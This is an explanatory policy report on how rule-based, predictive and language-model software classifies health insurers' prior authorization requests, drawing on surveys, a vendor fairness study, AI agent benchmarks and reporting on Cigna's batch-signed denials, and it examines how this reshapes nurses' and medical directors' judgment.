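# How the clinician's role changes when algorithms classify prior authorization requests

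## How prior authorization review works and where classification enters it

Prior authorization is a health insurer's decision, made before treatment, about whether to cover a service or drug that a doctor has requested. Insurers in the United States use it to screen out care they consider unnecessary or needlessly expensive, but doctors mostly experience it as paperwork and delay. Medicare Advantage plans are the private alternative to the federal Medicare program for older and disabled people. They made nearly 53 million of these decisions in 2024 and denied about 7.7 percent of the requests, according to AcademyHealth's *Prior Authorization Reform* (2026).

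Prior authorization is one form of utilization review, the insurer's assessment of whether care is medically necessary. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a health policy research organization, lists it alongside concurrent review, which takes place during care, and retrospective review, which takes place afterwards. Nurses and doctors who work for the insurer or its contractor have long done this work by reading the file. Software now classifies many requests into categories such as "approve" or "send to a nurse" before any clinician opens them, and the clinician then takes over.

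People disagree about how algorithmic classification changes the clinician's job. Some think it divides the work sensibly, with software clearing routine requests and clinicians gaining time for hard ones. Critics say clinicians end up signing denials that an algorithm has in effect already made. Others want the law to require that a licensed clinician decide every denial. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether reviewers still judge independently after seeing the algorithm's answer, what it means when they rarely depart from that answer, how the change affects their sense of their profession, and how far the results can be explained by the way insurers and vendors make money. Few researchers have studied insurers' reviewers directly, and most of the evidence is American.

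### One request, from submission to external review

Suppose a 58-year-old man has back pain and his doctor wants an MRI of his lower spine. The doctor's office sends the insurer a form with a diagnosis code and a procedure code, and attaches notes from recent visits. A 2024 survey by the insurers' trade association, AHIP (2025), found that 45 percent of requests for medical services were still sent by phone, fax or post. Physicians told the American Medical Association that they each handle about 39 requests a week, which takes them and their staff 13 hours.

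At intake, clerks or software check that the man has coverage, that his plan includes the scan, that the doctor is in the plan's network and that the file is complete. A request can fail here before anyone considers whether the scan is medically necessary. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, separates these administrative denials from denials based on medical necessity, the only kind that calls for clinical judgment.

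The nurse reviewer then opens the file and compares it with the plan's written criteria. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of this workflow built to test AI agents, divides the nurse's task into finding the right policy, reading the chart, and recording how the two compare in a structured form. Its handbook for simulated staff covers both insurers' and providers' work and contains 1,290 documents. Suppose the plan covers the scan after six weeks of physical therapy without improvement, or immediately if the patient shows signs of nerve damage. The notes record four weeks of therapy. The nurse can either approve a request or pass it on, and this one goes to the medical director, a physician who decides the requests the nurse did not approve.

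The medical director reads the same file and the nurse's notes, but must decide more broadly whether this patient needs the scan even though he does not meet the six-week requirement. The director can approve the request, approve less than the requesting doctor asked for, or deny it. A formal decision to deny or reduce coverage based on medical necessity is called an adverse determination.

Around this point the treating doctor may ask for a peer-to-peer call, a conversation with the medical director. In this case, the doctor mentions that the patient has begun to drag his left foot, a sign of nerve damage that satisfies the second branch of the criteria. Both reviewers had overlooked this sign in the file, where it appeared in one sentence of a physical therapist's note. The medical director approves the scan.

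Without the call, the patient and his doctor would have received a denial letter with the reason and instructions for an appeal. In an internal appeal, the insurer reviews the case again, usually with a different clinician and often with new documents. The next stage is external review by an organization independent of the plan. Medicare Advantage plans must forward a case automatically if they uphold their own denial. External medical review is not automatic for Medicaid managed care plans (private insurers that states pay to cover people on low incomes) or Affordable Care Act marketplace plans. Few cases get this far, since patients and doctors appeal only about one in nine Medicare Advantage denials.

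Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid managed care plans have had to complete this process within seven days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one.

### Medical necessity, and why a yes is easier than a no

Medical necessity is the standard a service must meet for the plan to cover it. In practice, it depends on the patient's circumstances and on written criteria, which the plan may write itself or license from a publisher. Regulations limit which criteria plans can use. For example, a 2023 federal rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to apply traditional Medicare's coverage rules instead of stricter ones of their own.

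Denying a request takes more medical judgment than approving one. If the man with back pain had completed six weeks of therapy, he would have qualified, and anyone who reads charts carefully could have confirmed it. But the criteria can't cover every patient, so when someone doesn't meet them, a reviewer with medical judgment has to decide whether there is a good reason to make an exception. A denial also overrules a doctor who has examined the patient. A wrong approval initially costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial deprives the patient of care. Insurers have therefore let nurses approve requests but reserved denials for physicians, an arrangement that federal and state rules now partly require.

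Lax approval also costs money. Traditional Medicare reviews very little in advance, and its spending on skin substitutes, a type of wound dressing, rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. AcademyHealth reports that Medicare Advantage plans, which restricted these products, spent about 93 percent less on them for clinically similar patients.

### Four points at which software enters

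MACPAC reports that, based on publicly available information, most health plans let software approve a request or refer it to a person but do not let it issue a denial. This does not establish whether the software may recommend a denial. In an approve-or-escalate design, the software may only approve a request or send it to a person, without recommending denial. NORC's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance* (2024), which a research institute at the University of Chicago prepared for consumer representatives, describes such a system. A request arrives through an online portal, and the software tests it against criteria that the plan has programmed. The software approves common low-cost requests without any clinician at the insurer reading them, and sends the rest to a nurse. Vendors have reported median approval times as short as 29 seconds.

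Software can also gather evidence without deciding anything. In another of NORC's examples, the request waits in the nurse's queue while a program searches the claims history, the benefit rules, the doctor's submission and the plan's clinical guidance, and compiles the findings into one report. The nurse still makes the decision, but the report determines which facts the nurse sees first. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, worry that such summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. For the man with back pain, the decision would depend on whether the report included the sentence about his foot.

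A third use is to recommend denial. The software marks a request as failing the criteria, and a medical director accepts or rejects the recommendation. NORC also describes a system that may itself approve, deny or escalate requests, and that learns from what nurses do with the escalated cases. If they approve nearly every request for a certain treatment, the system starts to approve such requests on its own. A nurse's decision on one patient's case therefore also affects how the system handles later cases, and the system may repeat a mistake that a nurse makes habitually.

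The fourth use is to predict how long care should last. This matters most after a hospital stay, when a patient moves to a nursing facility or rehabilitation unit and the insurer must keep deciding whether to pay for more days. A model trained on earlier patients forecasts the length of stay, so the reviewer sees a predicted end date before reading the therapist's latest notes. Insurers already refuse much of this care before it starts. AcademyHealth reports that federal inspectors found Medicare Advantage plans denied 54 percent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 65 percent of those for long-term care hospitals. MACPAC, citing a Senate investigation, notes that one Medicare Advantage plan's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, as the plan was automating parts of its review. The timing suggests that the software may have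 contributed, but it does not separate the software's effect from that of a stricter policy adopted in the same years.

| Where software enters | What the clinician did before | What the clinician does now |
|---|---|---|
| Approving or escalating | Nurse read every request, easy ones included | Nurse reads only the requests that software did not approve |
| Gathering and summarizing evidence | Nurse searched the records for the relevant facts | Nurse starts from a compiled report and can check it against the records |
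| Recommending denial | Medical director formed a view from the file and the nurse's notes | Medical director accepts or rejects a proposed denial |
| Predicting length of care | Reviewer judged from progress notes when care should end | Reviewer weighs the patient's progress against a forecast |

### Rules, predictive models and language models

"Algorithm" covers three rather different technologies here, and each leaves the reviewer with a different thing to check.

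Code-matching rules are the oldest method. They form a flow chart of if-then statements, such as "if the request has this diagnosis code and that procedure code, approve it." People wrote every rule, so they can find and correct the one that produced a given result. But the rules can use only the information in the codes, and a code for low back pain doesn't show whether the patient is dragging a foot.

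A predictive model finds patterns in past cases. One insurer told state regulators that its system, from the vendor Cohere, compares the patient's attributes with requests that clinicians reviewed in the past, estimates the probability that the new request meets medical necessity, and approves it when the probability passes a set threshold. A higher threshold sends more files to nurses, so setting it is a staffing decision as well as a medical one. Such a model seldom shows what produced a particular score, so the clinician who receives a low-scoring file may have no reasoning to check. Mello and colleagues add that a model trained on an insurer's earlier denials treats even the wrong ones as correct.

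Language models, the technology behind chatbots, read and write ordinary text. Insurers are using or testing them to summarize clinical notes. The models can omit the fact that mattered or state a finding that appears nowhere in the chart, and the summaries sound confident even when they contain these errors. Catching the errors requires some understanding of how the models fail, and it means checking the source documents, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. When Mello and colleagues assessed tools at Stanford's own health system, they found that some of the administrative staff who prepare requests had very little of this understanding, and they suspect that insurers' claims staff have no more.

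Commercial products combine the three. According to the same insurer, Cohere's product turns faxed pages into data, extracts clinical facts from the text and applies fixed rules to them. An approval that the insurer describes as rules-based may therefore depend on a fact that a text-reading model extracted from a scanned page.

### A caseload of 1,000 requests

Some of the change in the reviewer's work does not depend on how good the software is. In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 80 fail the standard and should be denied. Medicare Advantage plans deny close to that share, although nobody knows what share they should deny. Without software, clinicians see all 1,000 files, so 8 percent of the files they see should be denied.

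Now let software approve 700 of the clear cases, and assume it gets every one of them right. The pile shrinks to 300 files and still holds all 80 that deserve denial:

80 ÷ 1,000 = 8 percent before, and 80 ÷ 300 ≈ 27 percent after.

The insurer denies the same 80 requests, and no patient is better or worse off except in waiting time, but the reviewer's work changes considerably. A reviewer who expected to approve every file used to be right 92 times in 100 and is now right 73 times in 100. A nurse who passes on a quarter of the files has not become stricter, because the easy approvals that used to break up the day no longer reach reviewers.

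When software handles the clear cases, clinicians' workload falls by less than the number of files they review. Suppose a clear case takes 5 minutes to review and any other takes 20, and software removes 700 clear cases from a caseload of 1,000. The full caseload took 9,500 minutes and the remaining 300 files take 6,000, so the number of files falls by 70 percent but the work falls by only 37 percent. If the insurer also cut its reviewing staff by 70 percent, clinicians would have 2,850 minutes for those 300 files, or nine and a half minutes each, which is less than half of what they need. Whether software gives clinicians more time for hard cases therefore depends on how many reviewers the insurer keeps.

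Triage prevents wrong denials only if reviewers would have wrongly denied some of the easy requests that the software clears. Suppose that, in the example, reviewers wrongly deny 5 percent of the requests that deserve approval. They would wrongly deny 46 if they reviewed all 920 such requests, but only 11 if they reviewed the 220 left after triage, so the software would spare 35 patients. This assumes that reviewers make mistakes as often on easy requests as on hard ones. If all 46 mistakes were on hard requests, clearing the easy ones would prevent none of them.

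Software will approve some requests that should have been denied. When it can only approve a request or escalate it to a reviewer, no reviewer sees those mistakes unless the insurer has someone read a sample of approved files.

### How many insurers use it

The fullest count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators work together. Sixteen states sent a questionnaire to large health insurers in October 2024, and 93 companies answered. NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* reports that 84 percent used AI for some purpose. Mello and colleagues, citing the same survey, report that 37 percent used it for prior authorization.

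The 37 percent figure is less certain than it appears. NAIC's table of business areas lists 18 companies with AI in production for prior authorization, but a separate question, about individual health plans alone, found 29 using it in production to review requests for approval. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, gives 29 percent, which matches 18 of the 62 answers that named a current or planned use. The survey's definition of AI adds to the uncertainty. It included generalized linear models, a long-established statistical method, but excluded systems that follow fixed rules, so an insurer that approves thousands of requests a day by matching codes could truthfully have answered that it did not use AI for prior authorization.

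Of 76 insurers that sell individual plans, 52 (68 percent) were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorization requests for approval, but only 9 (12 percent) to review them for denial. Four of those nine had such a system in production. Several companies wrote that they let vendors automate only approvals. All of this is self-reported, and MACPAC found in 2026 that federal and state officials still had few ways to see how Medicaid plans use automation.

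Newer figures are sparse and do not show a trend. In summer 2025, nearly 60 percent of medical plans reported using AI, according to DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2025). That is below the regulators' 84 percent, but the regulators had surveyed large insurers and counted simple statistical models as AI. When asked about particular tasks, 78 percent of responding plans said they used AI to process prior authorization requests, but a differently worded question in the same survey gave 44 percent. These percentages match 7/9 and 4/9, so the answers may come from only nine plans. The industry's intentions are clearer than its current practice. According to Becker's *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits' — and what's next*, it wants insurers to issue at least 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, which is faster than any staff of nurses could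 respond.

### How denial rates differ among insurers

In March 2026, a federal rule required insurers in several public programs to publish their prior authorization figures using a common set of measures for the first time. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compiles the figures from 14 large insurers. The rates below are for standard, non-urgent requests in 2025 and exclude prescription drugs.

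| Market | Average denial rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | Elevance, 5% | UnitedHealth Group, 17% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | L.A. Care Health Plan, 2% | Independence Health Group, 23% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | GuideWell, 3% | Centene, 25% |

The same insurer's denial rate can differ widely between markets. UnitedHealth denied 11 percent of requests in Medicaid, 17 percent in Medicare Advantage and 21 percent on the marketplaces. Median response times were about a day in all three markets, which KFF attributes at least partly to technology.

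Insurers do not have to report which services they denied, how many requests they received, or whether a person or a program made the decision, so the table cannot show which insurers are stricter or whose software is harsher. The number of requests matters a great deal. In earlier Medicare Advantage data, KFF found that insurers requiring more authorizations denied a smaller share of them, so denials per enrollee were about the same. Request volume may also help explain why the average here is 12 percent, while the 2024 figure for all Medicare Advantage requests was 7.7 percent. KFF weights each insurer by its enrollment, which gives less influence to companies that process large numbers of easy requests.

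In the invented caseload, an insurer that lets software approve the 700 clear requests denies 80 of 1,000 requests and reports a denial rate of 8 percent. If it stops requiring authorization in those 700 cases, which doctors would welcome, it still denies 80 requests, but its reported rate rises to 27 percent because only 300 requests remain.

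## The case for giving routine requests to software and hard ones to clinicians

Medicare Advantage plans approved about 92 percent of prior authorization requests in 2024. Insurers, software developers and some researchers in medical informatics argue that patients should not have to wait for a nurse to confirm an answer that is nearly always yes, and that the nurse should spend that time on requests where the answer is in doubt.

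Much of the wait is reading time. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) describe patient records that often run to hundreds of pages, many faxed or scanned, and guidelines that run to dozens. All three work for Anterior, which develops software for this kind of review. A trained reviewer can spend tens of minutes on the clinical part of one request, on top of the clerical work of sorting faxes and checking eligibility. They add that decisions can vary in quality even among trained reviewers. Supporters expect software to be faster and more consistent, although if it misreads a guideline, it may do so for every patient.

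Dozens of insurers adopted a version of this approach in a voluntary pledge that AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association announced in June 2025. Their goal is to issue 80 percent of electronic approvals in real time by 2027, counting only requests that arrive with all the clinical documents. They promised that medical professionals would continue to review every request they decline to approve for clinical reasons. They also promised to require authorization for fewer services, honor a patient's existing approval for 90 days after a change of plan, and explain their decisions more clearly. Because the 80 percent is a share of approvals, not of requests, an insurer could meet the target while denying more. An insurer that approves 900 of 1,000 complete electronic requests must issue 720 of those approvals in real time, but it would need to issue only 560 if it approved 700.

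If insurers approve nearly everything, they could stop requiring authorization. Some already exempt doctors whose past requests they almost always approved, which is called gold carding. Lenert, Lane and Wehbe (2023) see two problems with this in *Could an artificial intelligence approach to prior authorization be more human?* Approval criteria change, and a doctor may not notice until a few requests are denied. An exemption may also reward doctors for complying with the insurer at the expense of speaking up for their patients. Software that clears plain requests in seconds would keep the check and remove most of the delay, which is why its supporters prefer it to a general exemption.

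### How an approve-or-escalate system handles a request

Anterior's system uses the approve-or-escalate design. The software takes in the documents from the doctor's office and the insurer's guideline for the requested service. It uses language models and fixed logical structures that represent the guideline to compare the patient's record with each of the guideline's conditions. It then recommends approval or escalation, and a nurse reviews each escalated request in the usual way.

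The software would find that the man with back pain had done too few weeks of physical therapy. If it also found the therapist's sentence about his dragging foot, it would recommend approval, and his doctor would not need to argue the case by phone. If it missed the sentence, it would escalate the file, and the nurse and the medical director would each have a chance to find it.

The main attraction of this design is that only a person can refuse care. If the software overlooks a fact, it may delay the patient's scan, but the oversight alone won't cause a denial. The software's mistakes can also waste the insurer's money or a reviewer's time. The safeguard works as long as the people who receive escalated files read them afresh.

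An insurer still has to decide whether the software's approvals are final. If a nurse must confirm each one, the insurer gains a second opinion but saves little reading time. Most of the time savings that supporters promise come from approving requests without that confirmation.

### What Anterior measured

Selvaraj and colleagues compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions on 7,166 real requests under 27 guidelines. Nurses had reviewed every request, including those the software would have approved.

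| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended approval | 2,901 | 230 |
| Software recommended escalation | 203 | 3,832 |

The software and the nurses disagreed on 433 requests, or 6 percent. If the software had sorted the requests at random in the same proportions, it would have matched the nurses about half the time, so 94 percent agreement is substantial.

Selvaraj and colleagues combine two kinds of error in that 6 percent. In the 230 false approvals, the software recommended approving a request that the nurse referred to a physician. The insurer may then pay for care it would otherwise have refused, although the physician might have approved the request anyway. In the 203 unnecessary escalations, the software sent a person a request that the nurse then approved, so the patient waited needlessly. An insurer will worry more about false approvals and a patient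 more about unnecessary escalations, but a single error rate counts them equally. For an insurer thinking of letting the software's approvals stand without a nurse's review, the more useful figure is the share of recommended approvals that a nurse would have referred, which was 230 out of 3,131, or 7.3 percent.

The software would also save nurses less work in this sample than the usual argument implies. It recommended approval for 44 percent of requests, which would leave nurses with the harder 56 percent. The nurses approved only 43 percent of requests, so either insurers with approval rates around 90 percent approve many requests at a later stage, or this sample was unusually difficult. It contained only requests that a person had reviewed, so it would be missing any easy ones that a client had already cleared by other means.

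The 6 percent error rate is an average. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the rate differed between guidelines, but they do not publish the rate for each one. Five of the 27 guidelines supplied 63 percent of the cases, and half the guidelines had 99 cases or fewer. The software could therefore be excellent on common scans and poor on a rarely requested operation without much effect on the average.

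The study tested whether the software was fair to different groups of patients, not how accurate it was overall. Approval rates can differ between groups for good medical reasons, so the researchers compared error rates and decided in advance that a gap of less than five percentage points was too small to matter. The software disagreed with nurses on 5.8 percent of requests for women and 6.3 percent for men, and the figures for younger and older adults were the same. The rates were 5.9 percent for patients with Medicaid or marketplace plans and 5.7 percent for those with commercial insurance. The records gave the patient's race in only 13 percent of cases, too few to determine whether error rates differed by race.

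A margin of five percentage points is generous when the error rate is only 6 percent, since it would allow one group to have nearly twice the errors of another. For sex and age, though, the data rule out a gap of even two points. Pooling the errors is a more serious problem, because two groups could both have a 6 percent error rate while the software wrongly approved requests from one and wrongly delayed requests from the other.

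A larger problem is that Selvaraj and colleagues treat the nurse's decision as correct, so a case where the nurse was wrong and the software was right counts as a software error. If both missed the sentence about the dragging foot, the case counts as a success. They also do not report how often two nurses would disagree about the same file, which makes the 6 percent figure hard to interpret. If nurses differ from each other on 6 percent of files, the software is about as good as a second nurse, but if they differ on 1 percent, it is clearly worse. The omission matters because supporters cite variation between reviewers as one reason to automate.

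The nurses decided after the software had run. According to the paper, they used the same inputs as the software, presumably the patient's documents and the guideline. It does not state whether they could also see the software's recommendation. If they could, some may have deferred to it, and the true rate of disagreement would be higher than 6 percent. A better test would hide the recommendation until the nurse had decided.

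The study is still good evidence that software can sort requests much as nurses do, at least under these guidelines. The other half of the argument remains untested, because Selvaraj and colleagues did not measure how long nurses spent on the remaining files or whether they decided those files any better.

### Whose judgment the software should copy

Lenert and colleagues made an early case for this kind of automation in February 2023. The leading effort at the time was the Da Vinci Project, run by the health data standards body HL7, which aimed to turn insurers' criteria into rules that a computer could check against the medical record. Lenert and colleagues thought such rules were good enough for simple decisions, such as whether a patient had tried a cheaper drug first, but worked poorly when a patient's illness was getting worse or had partly responded to treatment. They also warned that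 patients, doctors and insurers value outcomes differently, and that automating the existing process would speed it up without adding a fair way to balance those interests.

Under the proposed alternative, the doctor's office would send a standard summary of the patient's record with every request, whatever the insurer, along with the doctor's note ordering the treatment. Expert panels that include patient representatives would judge a set of real cases and agree on which treatments were appropriate. Developers would train a neural network to reproduce those judgments. A certifying body would then test the network in public, on cases that national clinical leaders had decided. People would oversee the system and hear appeals.

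Anterior's nurses checked whether a request met the insurer's guideline, whereas Lenert's panels would judge whether the treatment suited the patient. A panel might find four weeks of physical therapy enough for a man whose pain was getting steadily worse, even though the guideline required six. The panels would also help with the problem Mello and colleagues raised, that models trained on an insurer's past denials learn from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. People with no stake in those denials would judge the training cases again.

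The article by Lenert and colleagues is a proposal and reports no experiment. They estimated that developers could adapt a model to a particular decision with 100 examples or fewer. That keeps the panels' work manageable, but 100 examples will include few patients with unusual combinations of illnesses, who are the most likely to need an exception. Lenert and colleagues were more concerned about training records that contain too few people from minority groups or with poor access to care, and they suggested that the country might need to assemble a representative dataset.

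The technical part of the proposal by Lenert and colleagues has held up well. In 2023 they conceded that a network deciding authorizations from clinical notes might sound like science fiction, and insurers now buy products that read such notes. But the panels and public certification they proposed have not been put in place. Anterior's software applies the insurer's own guidelines, and Cohere's estimates whether a request would be approved, based on cases that clinicians have already reviewed. Insurers have automated the judgments they were already making, which is roughly what Lenert and colleagues warned against.

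In their plan, the network can deny treatment as well as authorize it. Clinicians work on the panels before the network decides and on appeals afterward, so no clinician has to read an ordinary request when it arrives.

### Supervising the system instead of the case

In stronger versions of the argument, clinicians would stop reviewing individual requests and instead set the standards, check samples of the software's decisions and correct it when it goes wrong. Lenert and colleagues come closest to this position. The insurers that signed the 2025 pledge were more cautious, saying that medical professionals would still review every request an insurer declines to approve for clinical reasons. Selvaraj and colleagues call for routine, independent audits of whether automated systems are fair to different groups of patients, but do not propose ending case review.

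The best reason to have clinicians supervise the software is that one correction can help many patients. Suppose the software ignores physical therapists' notes, and this makes the result wrong in 1 of every 200 requests. A nurse who spends 20 minutes on each file will need about 67 hours to find one such case. If she supervises the software and the insurer acts on what she finds, then at 100,000 requests a year she helps 500 patients, rather than the one she would help by only reviewing cases.

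This works only when the software's errors follow a pattern. If it misses a different detail in each file for no consistent reason, finding one error does little to prevent the next. Supervision also requires software that can do the whole job, including the medical director's part and the phone call with the treating doctor. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues tested how close AI agents were to doing the whole job.

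### AI agents in the reviewers' jobs

Here, an AI agent is a language model that operates other software on its own. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and the programs that run them on 25 insurer cases, with three attempts at each case. Cases began at intake, nurse review, physician review or a peer-to-peer call, and the agent had to complete all the remaining steps. To pass, it had to reach the right outcome, record its findings on each criterion, and produce the required letters. A second language model also had to agree that the agent's reasoning rested on the correct policy.

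The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6, passed 41.3 percent of its attempts at insurer review. Across all 75 tasks in the benchmark, which also covered doctors' offices and care management, it passed 28.0 percent. Judging from the scores, it passed ten of the insurer cases every time, failed fourteen every time, and passed the other one once. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 32 percent of its attempts but only three cases every time. A healthcare worker who had not helped build the test passed four of the five insurer cases they attempted, but five cases are too few to give a reliable human score.

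The scores below are averages over all 30 combinations, so they include some weak models. Each one covers between one and four cases.

| Correct outcome | Agent took over at nurse review | Agent took over at physician review | Agent took over at peer-to-peer call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 22.2% | 7.2% | 56.1% |
| Deny | 9.4% | 0.0% | 53.9% |
| Ask for more information | 0.6% | 11.1% | No cases |

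The peer-to-peer call was the easiest stage by Chen and colleagues' own figures, though they describe it as the hardest. One likely reason is that the nurse's and physician's records were already complete when the agent took over, so it had less to do. The call also had to end in approval or denial, which left fewer ways to go wrong. The doctor on the other end was a language model, and in one successful case it conceded both disputed points, which a real doctor with a patient to defend might not have done.

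Some of these results favor dividing the work. At nurse review, the agents did better on requests that deserved approval than on those that deserved denial. They also did better with short policies, passing 28 percent of attempts when the policy had up to five criteria and 6 percent when it had ten or more. The strongest evidence against dividing the work is their 0.6 percent pass rate at nurse review on files that needed more information, because an approve-or-escalate system has to recognize when a file does not contain enough to justify approval.

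Bad medical judgment explains only some of the low scores. In just under half of the failed insurer attempts, the agent misjudged the clinical facts or misread the policy. In most of the others, it skipped a step, sent a faulty command or ran out of time. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each of five steps right 85 percent of the time will finish only 44 percent of cases without an error. Anterior's software had to make only one choice between two answers, so its 94 percent agreement with nurses is compatible with these much lower scores.

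Two further tests were closer to the work of a whole department. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 all 25 insurer cases in one session, its score fell from 32.0 to 2.7 percent. The agents tested this way opened many cases at once and left most of them unfinished. An insurer could avoid that by starting a new session for each case. In the second test, the researchers had one agent prepare requests for a doctor's office and another review them for the insurer. None of the 23 requests got through correctly on both sides, and this failure would be harder to fix. Five of the requests needed a peer-to-peer call, but neither agent asked for one. In the back pain case, a peer-to-peer call got the scan approved.

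Models released since then score higher, at least on related work. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) has 135 tasks in which an agent uses a simulated medical record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system to request authorizations, contest denials and order medical equipment. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists two newer Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, at 51.9 percent each. Anthropic ran that test itself, with one attempt per task and prepared instructions for each website, and cautions that the scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. The tasks are also mostly the work of a doctor's office, such as filling in an insurer's form, and doing them correctly does not show that a model can decide whether a patient needs a scan.

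Companies are now trying agents on this work outside the laboratory. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reports tests on referrals and prior authorizations at CVS Health and Cigna, which both own large insurers. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) gives an example from the doctor's side, where someone requesting an MRI has to find the facts in a patient's record and enter them on the insurer's website. Agents that do this well could help insurers meet their 2027 target without changing how they review requests, because the target covers only requests that arrive complete.

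## The case that clinicians end up signing the algorithm's denials

Letting software handle routine requests protects patients only if clinicians review the rest independently, and critics say that clinicians often don't. In their view, the software has in effect made the decision before a doctor opens the file, and the doctor only signs the denial letter. Senate investigators, patients suing UnitedHealth, and Stanford researchers including Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, have each made this argument. The American Medical Association's surveys suggest that many physicians share the concern.

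Insurers and critics agree that doctors sign the denials. They disagree about whether the signature changes anything, which depends on how many denials would have gone out without a doctor. In one Cigna program, probably nearly all of them would have, although that program reviewed bills for past care, not prior authorization requests. Nobody outside UnitedHealth knows how many would have for nH Predict, the company's tool and the best known in the dispute.

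### Cigna's PxDx

In the fall of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary." A medical director at the company had signed the denial letter. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal records, that the same medical director had denied about 60,000 claims in a single month.

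Cigna had processed the bill with a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." The company keeps a list of the diagnoses that justify certain tests and treatments. Software checks the procedure and diagnosis codes on a bill against this list, and Cigna pays automatically if they match. Otherwise, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, who signs such denials in batches. Former Cigna doctors said they signed without opening the patient's file, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

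Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average pace.

Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team built PxDx, told ProPublica that Cigna wanted the system because an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, which had made it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. That cost had protected patients with small claims, but batch signing removed most of it, so Cigna could refuse claims it would previously have paid. In 2014, for example, the company considered adding a nerve test to the system that it had been covering without review. Staff estimated that Cigna would refuse more than 17,800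 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna paid. His case shows that a doctor who reviews the individual claim can also get it wrong.

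Cigna responded that the story was full of errors. It described PxDx as simple sorting technology that matches codes and involves no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. Cigna said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after patients have received them, so no one goes without care. It said it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims PxDx checks. According to Cigna, doctors can resubmit a failed claim with a different diagnosis code, and those in its network should not bill patients for the refused amount. Cigna added that the savings go to its clients, such as employers, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

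Most of Cigna's reply is compatible with what the reporters found. If the 300,000 denials were the 6 percent that failed, PxDx checked about 5 million claims in those two months, and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. Code matching is still an algorithm, though far simpler than a predictive model. Cigna did not address the average of 1.2 seconds per case. It said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match, whereas Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

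Cigna also compared PxDx with Medicare's automatic checks. When a code fails those checks, Medicare issues an administrative denial and does not present it as a doctor's judgment. Cigna, however, told van Terheyden over a physician's signature that his test was medically unnecessary. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna would have been open to less criticism if it had labeled the denial as automatic.

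### Four minutes for a prior authorization

Debby Day's account is closer to prior authorization. She became a medical director at Cigna in 2005 and reviewed requests that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) checked her account against emails, a recorded phone call and Cigna's spreadsheets for tracking its doctors.

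When a nurse recommended denial, the nurse also drafted the wording. According to Day, a doctor in a hurry could paste in the draft and go to the next case. She and another former medical director said people at Cigna called this "click and close." Day preferred to check the records. She found that a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary when the patient had injured a hip. In another case, Cigna had refused a test for a patient it believed had a sexually transmitted disease, and Day worked out that the patient had toenail fungus.

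Each month Cigna sent more than 70 of its doctors a spreadsheet that compared their output. In early 2022 it listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests and four and a half minutes for a hospital discharge decision. It also gave each doctor a score. The reporters found that they could reproduce 87 percent of the scores with a simple formula:

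score = (number of cases × handle time for each type) ÷ time worked.

All but one of the remaining scores came within one or two percentage points. Under this formula, a doctor who handled only prior authorizations would need to complete 15 an hour, or one every four minutes, to score 100 percent. In October 2020 Day's managers told her to reach at least 70 percent or risk losing her job. For a doctor handling only prior authorizations, that means 10.5 an hour, or a little under six minutes each. The target was slightly below the median for Cigna's medical directors, so more than half of them were working at least that fast. Day took months of leave for depression and retired in 2022.

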